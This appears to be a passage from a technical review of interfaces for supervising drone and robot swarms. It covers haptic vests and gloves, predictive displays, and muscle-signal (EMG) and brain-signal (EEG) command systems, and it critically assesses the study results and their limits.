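Operators use their eyes for most of the work, so some researchers have tried to move warnings to the skin. Wang, Xing and colleagues tested a vest with 40 small vibration motors in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026). Eighteen people watched a simulated self-driving ground vehicle in some trials and a drone in others. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles or drones closed in from different directions. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

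In the ground trials, hazards could come from eight directions, and a one-second vibration on the back showed the direction. In the drone trials, hazards could be in any of 14 positions at three heights. The back of the vest showed the horizontal direction, and the front vibrated at the upper chest if the hazard was above or at the abdomen if it was below.

Each person did three trials with each vehicle under each of three conditions: camera views on three large monitors, the vest with the monitors off, and both together. After every trial, they rated their awareness and workload.

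| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, ground vehicle | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, ground vehicle | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Across the two vehicles, people rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, with or without screens, than with screens alone. They rated their understanding of the situation significantly higher only when they had both the vest and the screens. Workload did not differ significantly between the displays, but with 18 people the study could easily have missed a small increase. The drone was harder to monitor than the ground vehicle in every condition.

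These results concern only touch. A one-second tone announced the hazards in all three conditions, so the experiment can't show what the tone contributed.

The study also doesn't separate the effect of touch from the effect of being told where to look. The vest pointed directly to each hazard, while people with only screens had to find them in four camera views. An arrow on the screen might have helped as much as the vibration. Wang and colleagues analysed only the ratings and did not report how often people located the hazards correctly, so the vest may have made people more confident without making them more accurate.

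Each participant also watched only one vehicle at a time. A vibration on the left has an obvious meaning when there is one drone, but an operator of 50 would first need to know which drone it refers to.

### Feeling a formation stretch

Touch may be better suited to information about a whole group. *SwarmTouch* (Tsykunov, Agishev and colleagues, 2019) describes a glove with a vibration motor on each fingertip. The operator leads a formation of small drones by moving the gloved hand. Software connects the drones as if by springs, so the formation stretches when the hand moves quickly and contracts when the hand slows down. Obstacles can also change the formation's shape. A stretched formation may split around an obstacle, and drones in a contracted one may hit each other.

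The order of the vibrations shows how the spacing is changing. They run from the middle finger outwards when the drones are moving apart, and from the outer fingers inwards when they are moving closer together. The strength of the vibrations shows the current spacing, with the outer fingers vibrating harder than the middle one when the formation is stretched. A wave across the whole hand means the formation has drifted to one side.

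After 5 to 10 minutes of practice, 22 people identified 76.8% of the vibration patterns correctly. They recognised a drift to the left 97.7% of the time, but a contracted formation that was still closing up only 40.3% of the time. They usually mistook it for a normally spaced formation that was closing up, so they felt the order of the vibrations but misjudged their strength. On average, they answered 3.5 seconds after the pattern ended.

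That was too slow for small drones in a room five metres across. For a flight test, Tsykunov and colleagues designed four simpler patterns, which eight people recognised in all 160 trials. The new patterns still showed whether the formation was stretched or contracted, but they showed which way to move the hand instead of which way the formation had drifted.

Six men then guided three real drones between obstacles, first by touch alone and then by sight alone.

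| | Touch | Sight |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 0.08 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Length of path | 6.00 m | 3.76 m |
| Average error in the formation's area | 0.010 m² | 0.007 m² |

All six got through using touch, although drones collided in two runs, which the researchers repeated. The researchers judged that the formation kept its shape about equally well in both conditions, but the average error was about 40% larger with touch. The sight runs always came after the touch runs, so practice may have added to sight's advantage.

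The glove therefore looks useful as a backup when the video fails. There is less evidence that it helps when the operator already has a good view, because people in preliminary flights who had both the view and the glove ignored the vibrations. Tsykunov and colleagues expect it to help more outdoors, with larger formations that change shape slowly. They also cite an experiment in which a wearable device squeezed the user to show how well ten simulated drones were staying connected. The device improved almost every measure.

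### What holds across studies

*A meta-analysis of human-system interfaces in unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) swarm management* (Hocraffer and Nam, 2017) examined 27 papers and found that situational awareness generally improves when users can adapt the display to themselves and the mission, and when the swarm has more autonomy, which reduces the operator's workload.

FleetScape's pilots illustrate the first finding, at least for people working alone. Most pilots arranged the panels once and left them in place, but two kept moving them during the mission. The second finding has a limit, since operators with too little to do become bored and distracted.

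The evidence on using other senses is weaker. *Current Challenges in Mission Planning Systems for UAVs*, a review by Huttner and Friedrich from the German Aerospace Center, summarises the meta-analysis. Two studies found that adding controls such as speech and touch reduced errors, sped up commands and lowered workload, particularly for beginners. According to the meta-analysis, feedback through vibration, motion or sound can be expected to bring a significant benefit, but more research is needed. The meta-analysis also recommends limiting how often operators must switch between drones and tasks, and it found very few guidelines that apply to swarms in general.

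Huttner and Friedrich reviewed 25 papers from 2017 to 2023 on displays for drone missions. Not all of the papers were about swarms. Of the 25, nine were experiments and eight mainly demonstrated an idea. Designers still have to test most choices on their own system.

### Old data and predicted positions

All these displays depend on reports that may arrive late or not at all. In Walker and colleagues' delay experiment, operators had to wait 20 seconds to see a command's effect. The predictive display drew a lighter shadow ahead of each robot to show where the robot would be in 20 seconds if it kept its current speed and heading. If the operator had sent a command 3 seconds earlier, the shadow extended only 17 seconds ahead, to the point where the robot would start to obey the command.

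The display recovered most of the missed targets and also helped people search the areas with the most targets, which they covered at 1.47 square metres per second without delay, 0.98 with delay and 1.24 with delay and prediction. Walker and colleagues conclude that prediction removed the harm caused by delay, because results with prediction did not differ significantly from those without delay. But with only 21 people, a real difference could have gone undetected. Walker and colleagues also don't report a direct test between the delayed displays with and without prediction.

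Prediction does not always help. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues, 2017) tested conventional and virtual-reality displays, each with and without prediction, for no more than three robots. According to Butters and colleagues, virtual reality improved awareness without adding workload, while prediction had no significant effect. Operators also used virtual reality in the US trials with about 100 robots.

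A prediction can also look exact and be wrong. Walker and colleagues' robots moved at half a metre per second, so a shadow could be 10 metres ahead of the last reported position. If a robot got stuck just after that report, the operator might believe it was about to search the area around its shadow, which would be beyond the robot's 4-metre detection range.

The possible error grows with the age of the report. Without any other information, a drone could be anywhere within a circle around its last known position, with

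radius = top speed × age of the report

A drone that can fly at 10 metres per second and disappeared behind a hill a minute ago could be up to 600 metres from its last known position. A growing circle around that position shows this uncertainty, which an icon alone would not, but 12 circles would soon cover much of the map. The display could then replace them with one outline marked "12 drones, no contact for 60 seconds".

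FleetScape shows uncertainty in a similar way. The simulator shifted the drones' reported positions by up to 3 metres, and the sandtable showed the size of the uncertainty around each drone. When the uncertainty exceeded 1 metre, the display marked the drone's signal as lost, and a drone on automatic inspection stopped until the pilot stepped in. During these failures, pilots used the sandtable only for rough positions and relied on the camera for precise flying.

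The simulator could show the right amount of uncertainty because it had created the position error. A real drone may not have an accurate estimate of its position error, and a small uncertainty circle around the wrong position would make the operator more confident in that position.

A summary can mislead in the same way if it leaves out robots that have stopped reporting. Tuzov and colleagues' system reported that all robots had arrived after it had dropped one from the list. A message such as "48 of 50 arrived, 2 not reporting" would have been harder to misread. An absence of alerts doesn't mean that all is well either, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't send an alert. The operator's computer has to detect overdue reports and raise the alert itself.

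## The case for biological signals, and control by muscle activity (EMG)

When the map shows that drone 31 has stopped, the operator still has to send another drone to its street. They normally do this with a mouse, a touchscreen or their voice. They could also use a biosignal, which here means electrical activity that sensors pick up from the body. Electromyography (EMG) measures this activity in muscles, and electroencephalography (EEG) measures it in the brain. In active biosignal control, the operator deliberately produces a signal as a command, for example by clenching a fist.

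Supporters argue that biosignals leave the operator's hands and eyes free, work in silence and take less time than other inputs. The same sensors can also track the operator's state, such as fatigue or workload, without a deliberate command.

### When hands, eyes and voice are busy

The case for biological signals is most convincing where other inputs fail. *Using arm and hand gestures to command robots during stealth operations* (Stoica, Assad and colleagues, 2012) describes a sensor sleeve from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for soldiers who have to move silently at night. These soldiers cannot speak to their robots, a camera cannot see their gestures, and they need their hands for other equipment. JPL first wanted to help astronauts, whose gloves make ordinary controls hard to use.

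Civilians can have the same difficulties. *Big data in myoelectric control* (2024) points out that a camera cannot read a hand in a pocket or behind someone's back, and that background noise interferes with speech. In the town search, an operator standing next to a generator might have to shout every order.

An armband leaves the hand free, but the wearer may be unable to give a command while using that hand for something else. Most of the muscles that bend the fingers are in the forearm, and they are active whenever a person grips something. A rescuer carrying a stretcher, for example, couldn't signal by clenching a fist because the hand would already be gripping the handle. A student project proposed at the University of Oslo would address this problem for pilots who direct drone swarms. It would record muscle activity during standard manoeuvres in a flight simulator, then test whether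 software can tell two deliberate commands from the ordinary muscle activity of flying.

The operator can make a gesture without looking for a button, but if the software sometimes misidentifies gestures, they have to look away from the map to check which command it registered. A spoken confirmation would let them keep watching the map, but it takes time.

### How much time a faster command saves

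A faster input device shortens only command expression, the last of the four parts of an interaction that Olsen and Wood identified. They judged from experience that this part is minor and did not measure it.

The fan-out formula shows what that means. Suppose each drone can work alone for 180 seconds and an interaction takes 20 seconds, of which 2 go on giving the command. Fan-out is then

180 / 20 + 1 = 10

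If giving the command took no time at all, it would be

180 / 18 + 1 = 11

Even a perfect biosignal device would therefore add only one drone. A display that saved the operator 2 seconds of working out the drone's situation would also add one. Faster commands would not shorten the time the operator takes to notice a problem, which made up most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's four-aircraft experiment.

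Mistakes can cancel the gain. Suppose an armband cuts the time to give a command from 2 seconds to 1, but the software misreads one command in five, and each mistake takes 10 seconds to notice and correct. Corrections then add 2 seconds on average, so an interaction takes 18 + 1 + 2 = 21 seconds, and fan-out falls from 10 to about 9.6. In this example, the armband saves time only if it misreads fewer than one command in ten.

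Faster input matters more when the other parts of the interaction are short. If an alert shows the problem and a suggested solution, the interaction might take 4 seconds, 2 of them spent entering the command. Removing those 2 seconds would raise the calculated fan-out from 46 to 91, although queues and monitoring would keep the real number much lower. Faster input also matters in teleoperation, where the operator gives commands continuously.

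### How much information a command carries

Comparing input devices by speed alone is misleading, because a fast device may make many mistakes. Researchers therefore often calculate an information transfer rate, which combines speed, accuracy and the number of possible commands. If a device offers *N* commands and recognises the right one with probability *P*, each selection carries

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (N − 1)]

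bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Choosing one of four commands without error carries log₂4 = 2 bits. The other two terms are negative and subtract what is lost because the receiver cannot tell which selections are wrong.

With four commands and 80% accuracy, the calculation is 2 − 0.26 − 0.78 = 0.96 bits. A 20% error rate removes more than half of the information.

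| Accuracy with four commands | Bits per selection |
|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.96 |
| 95% | 1.63 |
| 100% | 2 |

The bit rate is the bits per selection multiplied by the selections per minute. At one selection every 2 seconds, the device with 80% accuracy carries about 29 bits a minute.

A small set of gestures is a poor way to pick out one drone. Choosing one of 50 drones takes 5.6 bits of information. With four perfectly recognised gestures, the operator would need three in a row, which allows 64 combinations. At 80% accuracy, the operator would need about six on average, even with an ideal scheme for correcting errors. On a map, the operator could select the drone with one click. A command for the whole swarm avoids the problem because the operator doesn't have to pick out a drone.

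The formula assumes that the operator uses all commands equally often, that the device recognises them equally well and that every wrong answer is equally likely. It also treats all mistakes alike, although confusing "left" with "right" is usually less serious than confusing "hover" with "land". It doesn't count commands that the device detects when the operator intended none.

### From electrode to command

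To move a finger, the nervous system sends pulses to muscle fibres in the forearm or hand. The fibres produce electrical pulses as they contract, and an electrode on the skin picks up the sum of many of these. According to *DVRP-MHSI* (2024), which describes a test platform for controlling robot swarms, the voltages range from tens to hundreds of microvolts. Because the signal is weak, sensors usually measure the difference between two nearby electrodes. This largely cancels interference that reaches both equally, such as hum from electrical wiring.

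The next step is filtering. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a system that lets people with very limited use of their arms and legs control a robot at home. Its armbands record 256 channels, each 4,000 times a second. One filter removes the 60-hertz hum of the American power supply, and another removes everything below 20 hertz, where much of the signal comes from electrode movement. The software then cuts the signal into 80-millisecond windows, each with 320 measurements per channel.

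Many systems next reduce each window to a few numbers called features. JPL's BioSleeve, the sleeve for soldiers, used the standard deviation of each channel over the last half-second. The standard deviation is larger when the muscles under the electrodes are more active. Eight channels gave eight numbers, and each hand position produced a different pattern of them.

A classifier then matches the pattern to a gesture. With the BioSleeve, the user spent two to five minutes making each gesture so the software could find boundaries between the patterns. Many newer systems use neural networks, which can learn useful features from the signal by themselves.

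The last step is to reject movements that the operator did not mean as commands. With 80-millisecond windows, the software classifies 45,000 windows an hour. If it mistakenly detected a gesture in 0.1% of them and acted each time, the swarm would receive 45 false commands an hour. Designers can require the same result in several consecutive windows, but six windows last only about half a second. Scratching an ear can take longer, so this rule doesn't stop every false command.

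Designers can also let the operator switch the commands off. The home robot system has a neutral mode in which the screen shows the recognised gestures but the robot doesn't act on them. The user turns gesture control on by voice. To switch between controlling the robot's arm, gripper and wrist, they say a phrase or bend both wrists back for 0.2 seconds.

Muscles become electrically active a few hundredths of a second before the hand visibly moves. These steps usually cancel that small natural advantage of EMG, because the software needs longer than that to recognise the gesture.

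### Why a system that worked yesterday may fail today

The same gesture doesn't always produce the same signal. If an armband turns by about a centimetre, each electrode may move to its neighbour's old position, and the software may mistake one gesture for another. Stoica and colleagues explain that twisting the forearm has a similar effect because the skin slides over the muscles. They add that gel electrodes lose signal quality as they dry, while dry electrodes need constant pressure to keep good contact with the skin.

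Sweat also changes the contact between electrode and skin, and can carry current between neighbouring electrodes. As a muscle tires, its signal shifts towards lower frequencies and often becomes stronger for the same effort. Software that measures only signal strength may then mistake a tired, light grip for a firm one. A swarm operator working a long shift on a hot day would face both problems.

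Differences between people are larger still. In *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, Kaifosh and Reardon (2025) of Meta trained a separate gesture classifier for each of 100 people. More training data from one person improved the classifier a good deal for that person, even when they had taken the wristband off and put it on again, but hardly improved it for anyone else. For 98% of people, their own classifier worked better than any other person's.

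Researchers often avoid some of these problems by controlling the conditions. *Dual-Stream SPP-CNN for High-Precision sEMG Gesture Recognition in Human–Machine Interfaces* (2026) describes five gestures for driving a ground vehicle: forward, backward, left, right and stop. The researchers cleaned each person's skin and placed the electrodes by the same rule. They did not test misplaced electrodes, and they say their results apply only to standard placement.

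Whole-body movement may be easier to deal with. UC San Diego's *Wearable Lets Users Control Machines and Robots While on the Move* (2025) describes a device that combines EMG with motion sensors to recognise gestures while the wearer runs, rides in a car or floats on rough water. According to Neuroscience News' *Next-Gen Wearable Lets You Control Machines with Simple Gestures* (2025), the engineers trained its neural network on gestures together with the disturbances that such movements cause. They demonstrated the device with one robotic arm.

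### BioSleeve: five robots and one user

The BioSleeve controlled up to five small ground robots. The user could make all of them advance side by side or close in on a target from all directions, or could single out one robot for a different action. Stoica and colleagues reported that the system recognized 14 gestures with over 90% accuracy.

That figure combines two kinds of gesture. The software used EMG only for the five static hand positions, which signalled left, right, forward, backward and stop. For the nine gestures that involved movement, such as a wave, it used a motion sensor on the back of the hand. It was over 99% accurate on those nine, but it was tested on the same recordings it was trained on, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would recognise new gestures.

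The EMG result is also preliminary. All the data came from one person, who used the sleeve within about 30 minutes of calibration and did not take it off in between. The test therefore largely avoided problems from electrode shift, fatigue and differences between people.

*Towards Human-Friendly Efficient Control of Multi-Robot Teams*, a later JPL study by Stoica, Theodoridis and colleagues, used EMG to recognise 28 hand positions with over 97% accuracy. The user could combine these positions into sentences. In one example, the operator used 14 gestures to choose a subgroup of robots and tell it to drive forward automatically at 40% speed for 5 seconds. If the software recognises each gesture with 97% accuracy and the errors are independent, it gets all 14 right only about 65% of the time. The system can ask the user to confirm each command, but that causes a delay.

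The researchers also timed an operator guiding three robots through a simple maze. Steering them one at a time took 96 seconds. Steering a leader while the others repeated its commands took 79 seconds, and commanding all three together, with corrections to single robots where necessary, took 58. The operator used gestures each time, so the 38 seconds saved came from the group commands and not from EMG. The study did not compare the sleeve with a joystick.

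### Conduct-A-Bot: one drone, without calibration

In April 2020, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported on Conduct-A-Bot, a system from the university's computer science laboratory that let people fly a drone without calibrating the sensors to each user. Users stiffened the upper arm to stop the drone and clenched a fist to move it forward. They waved a hand to move it sideways, up or down, and rotated the forearm to turn it.

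Sensors on the biceps and triceps detected the stiffening, and an armband measured muscle activity and motion in the forearm. The turning commands came from a gyroscope in the armband and did not use EMG.

MIT CSAIL's *Controlling drones and other robots with gestures* (2020) describes software that adjusted to each user during the flight. It continuously clustered the incoming signals to separate gestures from other movements, and updated its thresholds as more data arrived. A neural network trained on earlier users recognised when the wrist bent.

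The software correctly identified about 94% of gestures when people made them in response to lights and were not controlling the drone. When they flew it through hoops, the drone responded correctly to 82% of more than 1,500 gestures, so accuracy in a cued test is a poor guide to accuracy in use. By the information formula, each of the eight gestures carries about 2.5 bits at 94% accuracy and 1.8 bits at 82%, which means each gesture conveyed over a quarter less information in flight.

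At that accuracy, the drone would respond wrongly, or not at all, to three or four of every 20 gestures. A person steering one drone can see this and try again, but the operator of a large swarm might not notice that an order had failed until the next reports arrived.

### Meta's wristband: new users and measured speeds

Meta addressed differences between people by collecting far more data. Its wristband has 48 electrode pins, which form 16 channels and the connections that reduce interference. It needs no gel, takes a few seconds to put on and sends 2,000 measurements a second from each channel to a computer.

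Kaifosh and Reardon report that between 162 and 6,627 people supplied training data, depending on the task. Participants took the band off during recording and put it back on in a slightly different position, so the neural networks learned from many placements as well as many people. Errors fell steadily as the number of people in the training data grew.

The researchers then tested the networks on people who had supplied no training data. In one task, 17 people moved a cursor along a line by bending the wrist. In another, 24 people used thumb swipes, taps and pinches to move through a grid, and in the last, 20 people wrote text with their fingers held as if around a pen. Everyone had a practice round and completed every trial without having to calibrate the band.

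| Task | Wristband | Other input |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with the cursor | 1.51 s | 0.68 s with a trackpad, 0.96 s with cameras tracking the wrist |
| Making gestures | 0.88 per second | 1.45 per second with a game controller |
| Writing | 20.9 words per minute | 25.1 by hand without a pen, 36 on a phone keyboard |

The wristband was slower in every comparison. The people in the camera comparison also moved the cursor with the wrist, so most of the difference between the wristband and the trackpad seems to come from reading the movement through the muscles, and a smaller part from using the wrist at all. This split is only approximate because the medians come from different groups of people.

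The wristband adds half a second to a gesture, so an operator already holding a game controller would lose time by switching to it. But an operator who first has to take the controller out of a bag could easily lose more than that half-second. Kaifosh and Reardon similarly argue that the wristband's lower speed is acceptable where people need an input device that is always available.

The networks recognised the seven actions in the grid task with 89% to 95% accuracy. That gives about 2.3 bits per gesture out of a possible 2.8, a much better result than Conduct-A-Bot's in flight, though the tasks differed. Some errors came from people making the wrong gesture, which also happened with the game controller. People improved with practice, from 0.72 to 0.88 gestures a second, and some benefited from coaching.

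EMG handwriting carried 528 bits a minute, compared with 100 to 300 for good EEG spelling systems. An operator could use it to silently write an order for a language model to turn into a plan, but at 20.9 words a minute, a 20-word order would take almost a minute.

Adding 20 minutes of a person's own handwriting data to the largest training set still cut the typical error rate by 16%, and people with the most errors generally improved the most. A swarm team could start with the general version and personalize it only for operators who need it. The study did not involve robots, and its training data came from people sitting at a computer, so it doesn't show how well the networks would work for someone climbing over rubble while holding a radio.

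### EMG with several robots

A few research teams have used EMG to direct groups of robots. In *Gesture based Human-Swarm Interactions for Formation Control using interpreters*, Suresh and Martínez (2018) let a user set a swarm's shape and formation with arm gestures and movements, which a consumer armband recorded and software translated into commands for the robots.

In *Safe Operations of an Aerial Swarm via a Cobot Human Swarm Interface* (2023), Abdi and Paley used eight gestures to control five small drones in a room. A closed fist made the drones take off and get into formation, and a pointing finger made them land. Bending the wrist up or down moved the formation by a metre, and bending it sideways turned the formation by 22.5 degrees. Pinching or spreading the fingers changed its radius by 25 centimetres.

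Each gesture applied to the whole formation, so adding drones would not have required more gestures. Software kept the drones away from each other and from the operator. But moving the formation ten metres would have taken ten gestures, which is slower than marking a point on a map.

In another test, the operator pointed at a place on the floor and made a gesture to call three drones there. This was closer to clicking on a map, but the system needed 12 cameras in the room to locate the operator. Abdi and Paley had criticised camera-based gesture control for needing a clear view of the operator, and their own system removed that need only for recognising the gesture. They also did all the gesture training and flights themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well other people would do.

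Two newer systems use both muscle and brain signals. The test platform in *DVRP-MHSI* includes an eight-channel EMG wristband and a brain–computer interface. *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm* (2026) tested how to combine brain signals (EEG) and EMG from several people to control two small quadcopters, which is almost the reverse of one person controlling many robots.

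Much of the recent EMG research concerns precise control of a single robot hand or arm. In *DexEMG*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the position of a person's hand from muscle activity, so that a robot hand could copy it. This is teleoperation, so it leaves the operator no attention for a second robot.

### Steering a swarm with the body

Gestures can also be read with motion sensors, which measure how the body moves. Many devices sold as EMG armbands contain them too. *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (September 2026) used motion sensing without EMG, and its 14 participants steered a swarm faster with their bodies than with a transmitter.

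The swarm had 15 simulated drones, and participants saw it through the camera of a drone at the back. They leaned forwards or sideways to move the swarm in that direction. They raised or lowered both hands to change its height, moved their hands apart to spread the drones out, and turned their heads to rotate the view. With the transmitter, they controlled the same five things with two sticks and a knob.

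Thirteen of the 14 people were faster with body motion than with the transmitter, and the average saving was about 22 seconds per course. This was probably because they could do several things at once. With body motion, they changed forward speed and spacing together 10.5% of the time they were giving commands, compared with 0.3% with the transmitter. The study found no difference in the number of crashes, how many drones lost contact with the group or how well people centred the swarm in the gates.

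However, the researchers calibrated the body controls to each person and smoothed the commands, but did neither for the transmitter, which may explain some of the body controls' advantage. A movement meant for one command could also trigger another, because leaning forward tended to lower the hands, which lowered the swarm.

Faster input helped here because the operators were steering continuously. It wouldn't help as much when an operator gives an order every few minutes. All 14 people found body motion more physically demanding, by an average of about 41 points on the 100-point NASA-TLX scale, after only two recorded runs. They wore a headset and held a controller in each hand, so their eyes and hands were occupied.

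Other studies use the hands alone. In *Personalized Human-Swarm Interaction through Hand Motion*, Macchini, De Matteïs and colleagues (2021) asked people to move as if they were controlling a simulated drone swarm, and most used their hands. The researchers then built controls around each person's movements, using a small hand-tracking sensor. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), hand movements change the kind of fluid the swarm behaves like. The user can therefore control how the robots flow around obstacles or push objects, as well as where they go.

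### What EMG adds to a camera, a glove or a button

EMG is most useful where each of the alternatives has a practical drawback.

| Input | Advantage over EMG | When EMG is better |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Nothing to wear | In darkness, or when the camera can't see the hand |
| Glove with bend sensors | Measures finger positions directly | When the operator needs bare fingers or other gloves |
| Motion sensor | Unaffected by sweat or muscle fatigue | For tensing a muscle without moving |
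| Button | Fast and hard to misread | When the operator can't hold or reach the device |

Silence alone is not a reason to choose EMG, because other controls are silent too, including a simple button. *A Fully Biomimetic Flexible Sensor* (2026) describes finger-joint sensors that measure how far each finger bends, which lets a soldier control a drone with silent gestures.

An ultrasound wristband is a new competitor to EMG. Popa (2026), in *MIT's ultrasound wristband tracks every finger movement*, reports that the band tracks 22 hand movements with a delay of 120 milliseconds and can control a robot hand in real time. It could offer some of the same advantages as EMG, since it doesn't need a camera or cover the fingers.

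EMG measures effort more directly than these devices do. A closed fist looks the same on camera whether the person squeezes lightly or hard, but the muscle signal changes. *Wearable Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Integrated Hand Intentions Decoding in Dynamic Teleoperation* (2026) describes an armband and a hand-mounted motion sensor that together estimate hand position, gesture and grip force at the same time. Operators used them to pour water with a robot hand. A swarm operator could perhaps squeeze harder to pull a formation closer together, but the experiments with groups of robots used gestures as on-off commands.

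For now, EMG suits a few group commands that the operator can repeat or undo, such as "hold position" or "continue". It should not be the only way to stop the swarm. If stop gestures failed as often as Conduct-A-Bot's gestures did in flight, the operator would have to repeat nearly one in five while the drones kept moving.

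## Control by brain activity (EEG)

With EEG, an operator could in principle give a command without moving, because software looks for patterns of brain activity that the operator produces on purpose. An EMG armband, by contrast, requires the operator to tense a muscle.

### What an electrode on the scalp picks up

The voltage of a single nerve cell is too small to detect at the scalp. An electrode registers a signal only when very many cells, spread over several square centimetres of the brain's surface, are active in step. The skull conducts electricity poorly, so it weakens and blurs the signal, and neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same mixture of activity. The signal at the scalp is usually a few tens of microvolts, and the change that carries a command can be smaller still. Blinking or clenching the jaw often produces a larger voltage.

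EEG follows changes in brain activity within milliseconds, so it can quickly show that the rhythm has changed in the part of the brain that controls the right hand, but it can't show which street the operator wants the drones to search.

### Five ways to give a command

In the best-known method, motor imagery, the operator imagines bending the left or right hand back at the wrist. At rest, the brain areas for the hands produce steady rhythms at about 8 to 12 and 18 to 26 hertz. Imagining a hand movement weakens these rhythms on the opposite side of the head. *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual decoding steps. The software keeps only the frequencies between 8 and 30 hertz and combines the electrode signals into four weighted sums. The weights make the signal as strong as possible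 for one hand and as weak as possible for the other. A simple classifier compares the strength of the four sums over four seconds and decides between left and right.

The operator can also imagine a picture, such as the swarm spreading out. This is a more natural way to ask for a formation, but the patterns of brain activity are harder to tell apart. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery* that this activity is more widely distributed than the activity of imagined movement. In a third method, the operator silently says a word such as "stop", which produces faint activity in the brain's language and speech areas. Decoders for imagined pictures and words often use the same filters, weighted sums and classifiers as decoders for imagined movement.

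The operator can choose a command by looking at one of several squares on a screen, each of which represents a command and flickers at a different rate. The visual area at the back of the brain responds at the same rate as the square, producing a signal called the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). The software compares the EEG recording with a reference wave for each rate and picks the rate with the highest correlation. In *A group brain-controlled method for UAVs using a hybrid paradigm*, the decoder distinguished a 7-hertz square from an 8-hertz one in 98.6% of trials. *Multi‐Channel Neural Interface for Neural Recording and Neuromodulation* describes a system with 12 such commands for a drone.

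The last method uses the brain's response to a rare event. The options on a screen flash in random order, and the operator counts the flashes of the one they want. About 300 milliseconds after each of those flashes, the voltage rises slightly, which gives the response its name, P300. A single response is hard to detect in the noise, so the software averages the responses to several flashes of each option and picks the option with the largest average. Averaging *n* responses divides random noise by √*n*. With six options and a flash every 0.2 seconds, flashing each option nine times takes about 11 seconds and cuts the noise to a third.

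The table gives typical figures. Those for imagined commands come from Canal and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and experiments at Korea University.

| Method | Signal recorded per command | Preparation for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement | about 4 s | 10 to 30 minutes of practice trials |
| Imagined pictures | 3 to 5 s | up to 90 minutes of practice trials |
| Imagined speech | about 2 s per repetition | about 200 practice trials |
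| Flickering targets | about 2 s | little or none |
| Rare flashes (P300) | often 5 s or more | a few minutes |

Brain responses to flickering and flashing targets are easier to decode because the software can look for them at a known rate or time. However, the operator has to keep looking at the targets while also needing to watch the swarm on the map.

### The Korea University swarm studies

In *Towards Brain-Computer Interfaces for Drone Swarm Control* (2020), Jeong, Lee and colleagues at Korea University tested whether EEG could carry commands for a whole swarm. Seven people who had never used a brain–computer interface watched a simulated swarm of 50 drones hover, split into two groups, disperse or gather. After a three-second pause, they pictured the same behaviour for four seconds. Each person did this 50 times for each behaviour.

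The software identified the behaviour correctly in 36.7% of trials, where guessing would give 25%. Individual scores ranged from 28.4% to 41.3%. Random guessing over 200 trials would reach 28.4% about one time in seven, so the lowest score does not show that the method worked for that person. The researchers decoded the signals afterwards from recordings, so the participants never controlled the simulated drones.

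In *Design of an EEG-based Drone Swarm Control System using Endogenous BCI Paradigms*, Lee, Ahn and colleagues (2020) compared three kinds of imagination in five people. Imagined movements of the left hand, right hand, both hands or feet stood for four flight directions. Imagined pictures stood for gathering, spreading out and splitting. The third kind used four imagined phrases, "go", "stop", "follow me" and "return". This study also used recorded EEG.

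Both studies trained a separate decoder for each person. Such calibration usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to Lee, Han and colleagues (2021) in *Subject-Independent Brain-Computer Interface for Decoding High-Level Visual Imagery Tasks*. To avoid it, they had ten people picture a swarm spreading out, gathering or hovering, then trained neural networks on data from nine of them and tested the networks on the other. They repeated this so that each of the ten was the test person once.

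The last column of the table uses the information formula from the comparison of input devices, which allows for the different numbers of commands.

| Study | What people imagined | Commands | Accuracy | Guessing | Bits per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 7 people | Pictures | 4 | 36.7% | 25% | 0.05 |
| 2020, 5 people | Movements | 4 | 51.1% | 25% | 0.23 |
| 2020, 5 people | Pictures | 3 | 53.2% | 33.3% | 0.12 |
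| 2020, 5 people | Speech | 4 | 41.9% | 25% | 0.10 |
| 2021, 10 people | Pictures | 3 | 72% | 33.3% | 0.45 |

In the five-person study, the person who scored best with imagined movement scored worst with imagined pictures, and the person who scored worst with movement scored best with pictures. With so few people this may be chance, but it suggests that operators should try more than one method before anyone concludes that EEG doesn't work for them.

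The 2021 result is the most encouraging, because it came from people whose data were not used to train the network. The 72% score is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from six networks tested on the same ten people. The other five scored between 64% and 69%. The tests also used recordings of people who sat still and knew exactly when to start imagining.

### Brain responses to a swarm, and a hybrid with a joystick

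Panagiotis Artemiadis's laboratory at Arizona State University began by studying how the brain responds when a person watches a swarm. In 2015, Karavas and Artemiadis looked for EEG responses to collective behaviour. Jeong and colleagues credit them with the first evidence that the brain represents what a swarm does as a group. Popular Science's *This Scientist Is Commanding A Swarm Of Drones With His Mind* reports that Artemiadis found this surprising because people don't need to understand swarms to move their own bodies.

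An operator who wants the swarm to gather has to produce a recognisable signal while the drones are still spread out, so a brain response to watching them gather is not enough to command them.

The laboratory's next system combined EEG with a joystick. Artemiadis considered joysticks unsuitable for collective commands such as surrounding and guarding an area. The user wore a cap with 128 electrodes, according to TechRadar's *How to control a bunch of drones with the power of thought*. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Drone Control* describes a 2016 test in which one person guided three real drones through a narrow loop. The person steered with the joystick and made the group shrink or expand by thinking about it. The brain signal controlled the spacing continuously in real time, rather than selecting it from a list. A later method from the same laboratory used imagined movement and speech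 to set a swarm's density and the shape of its formation.

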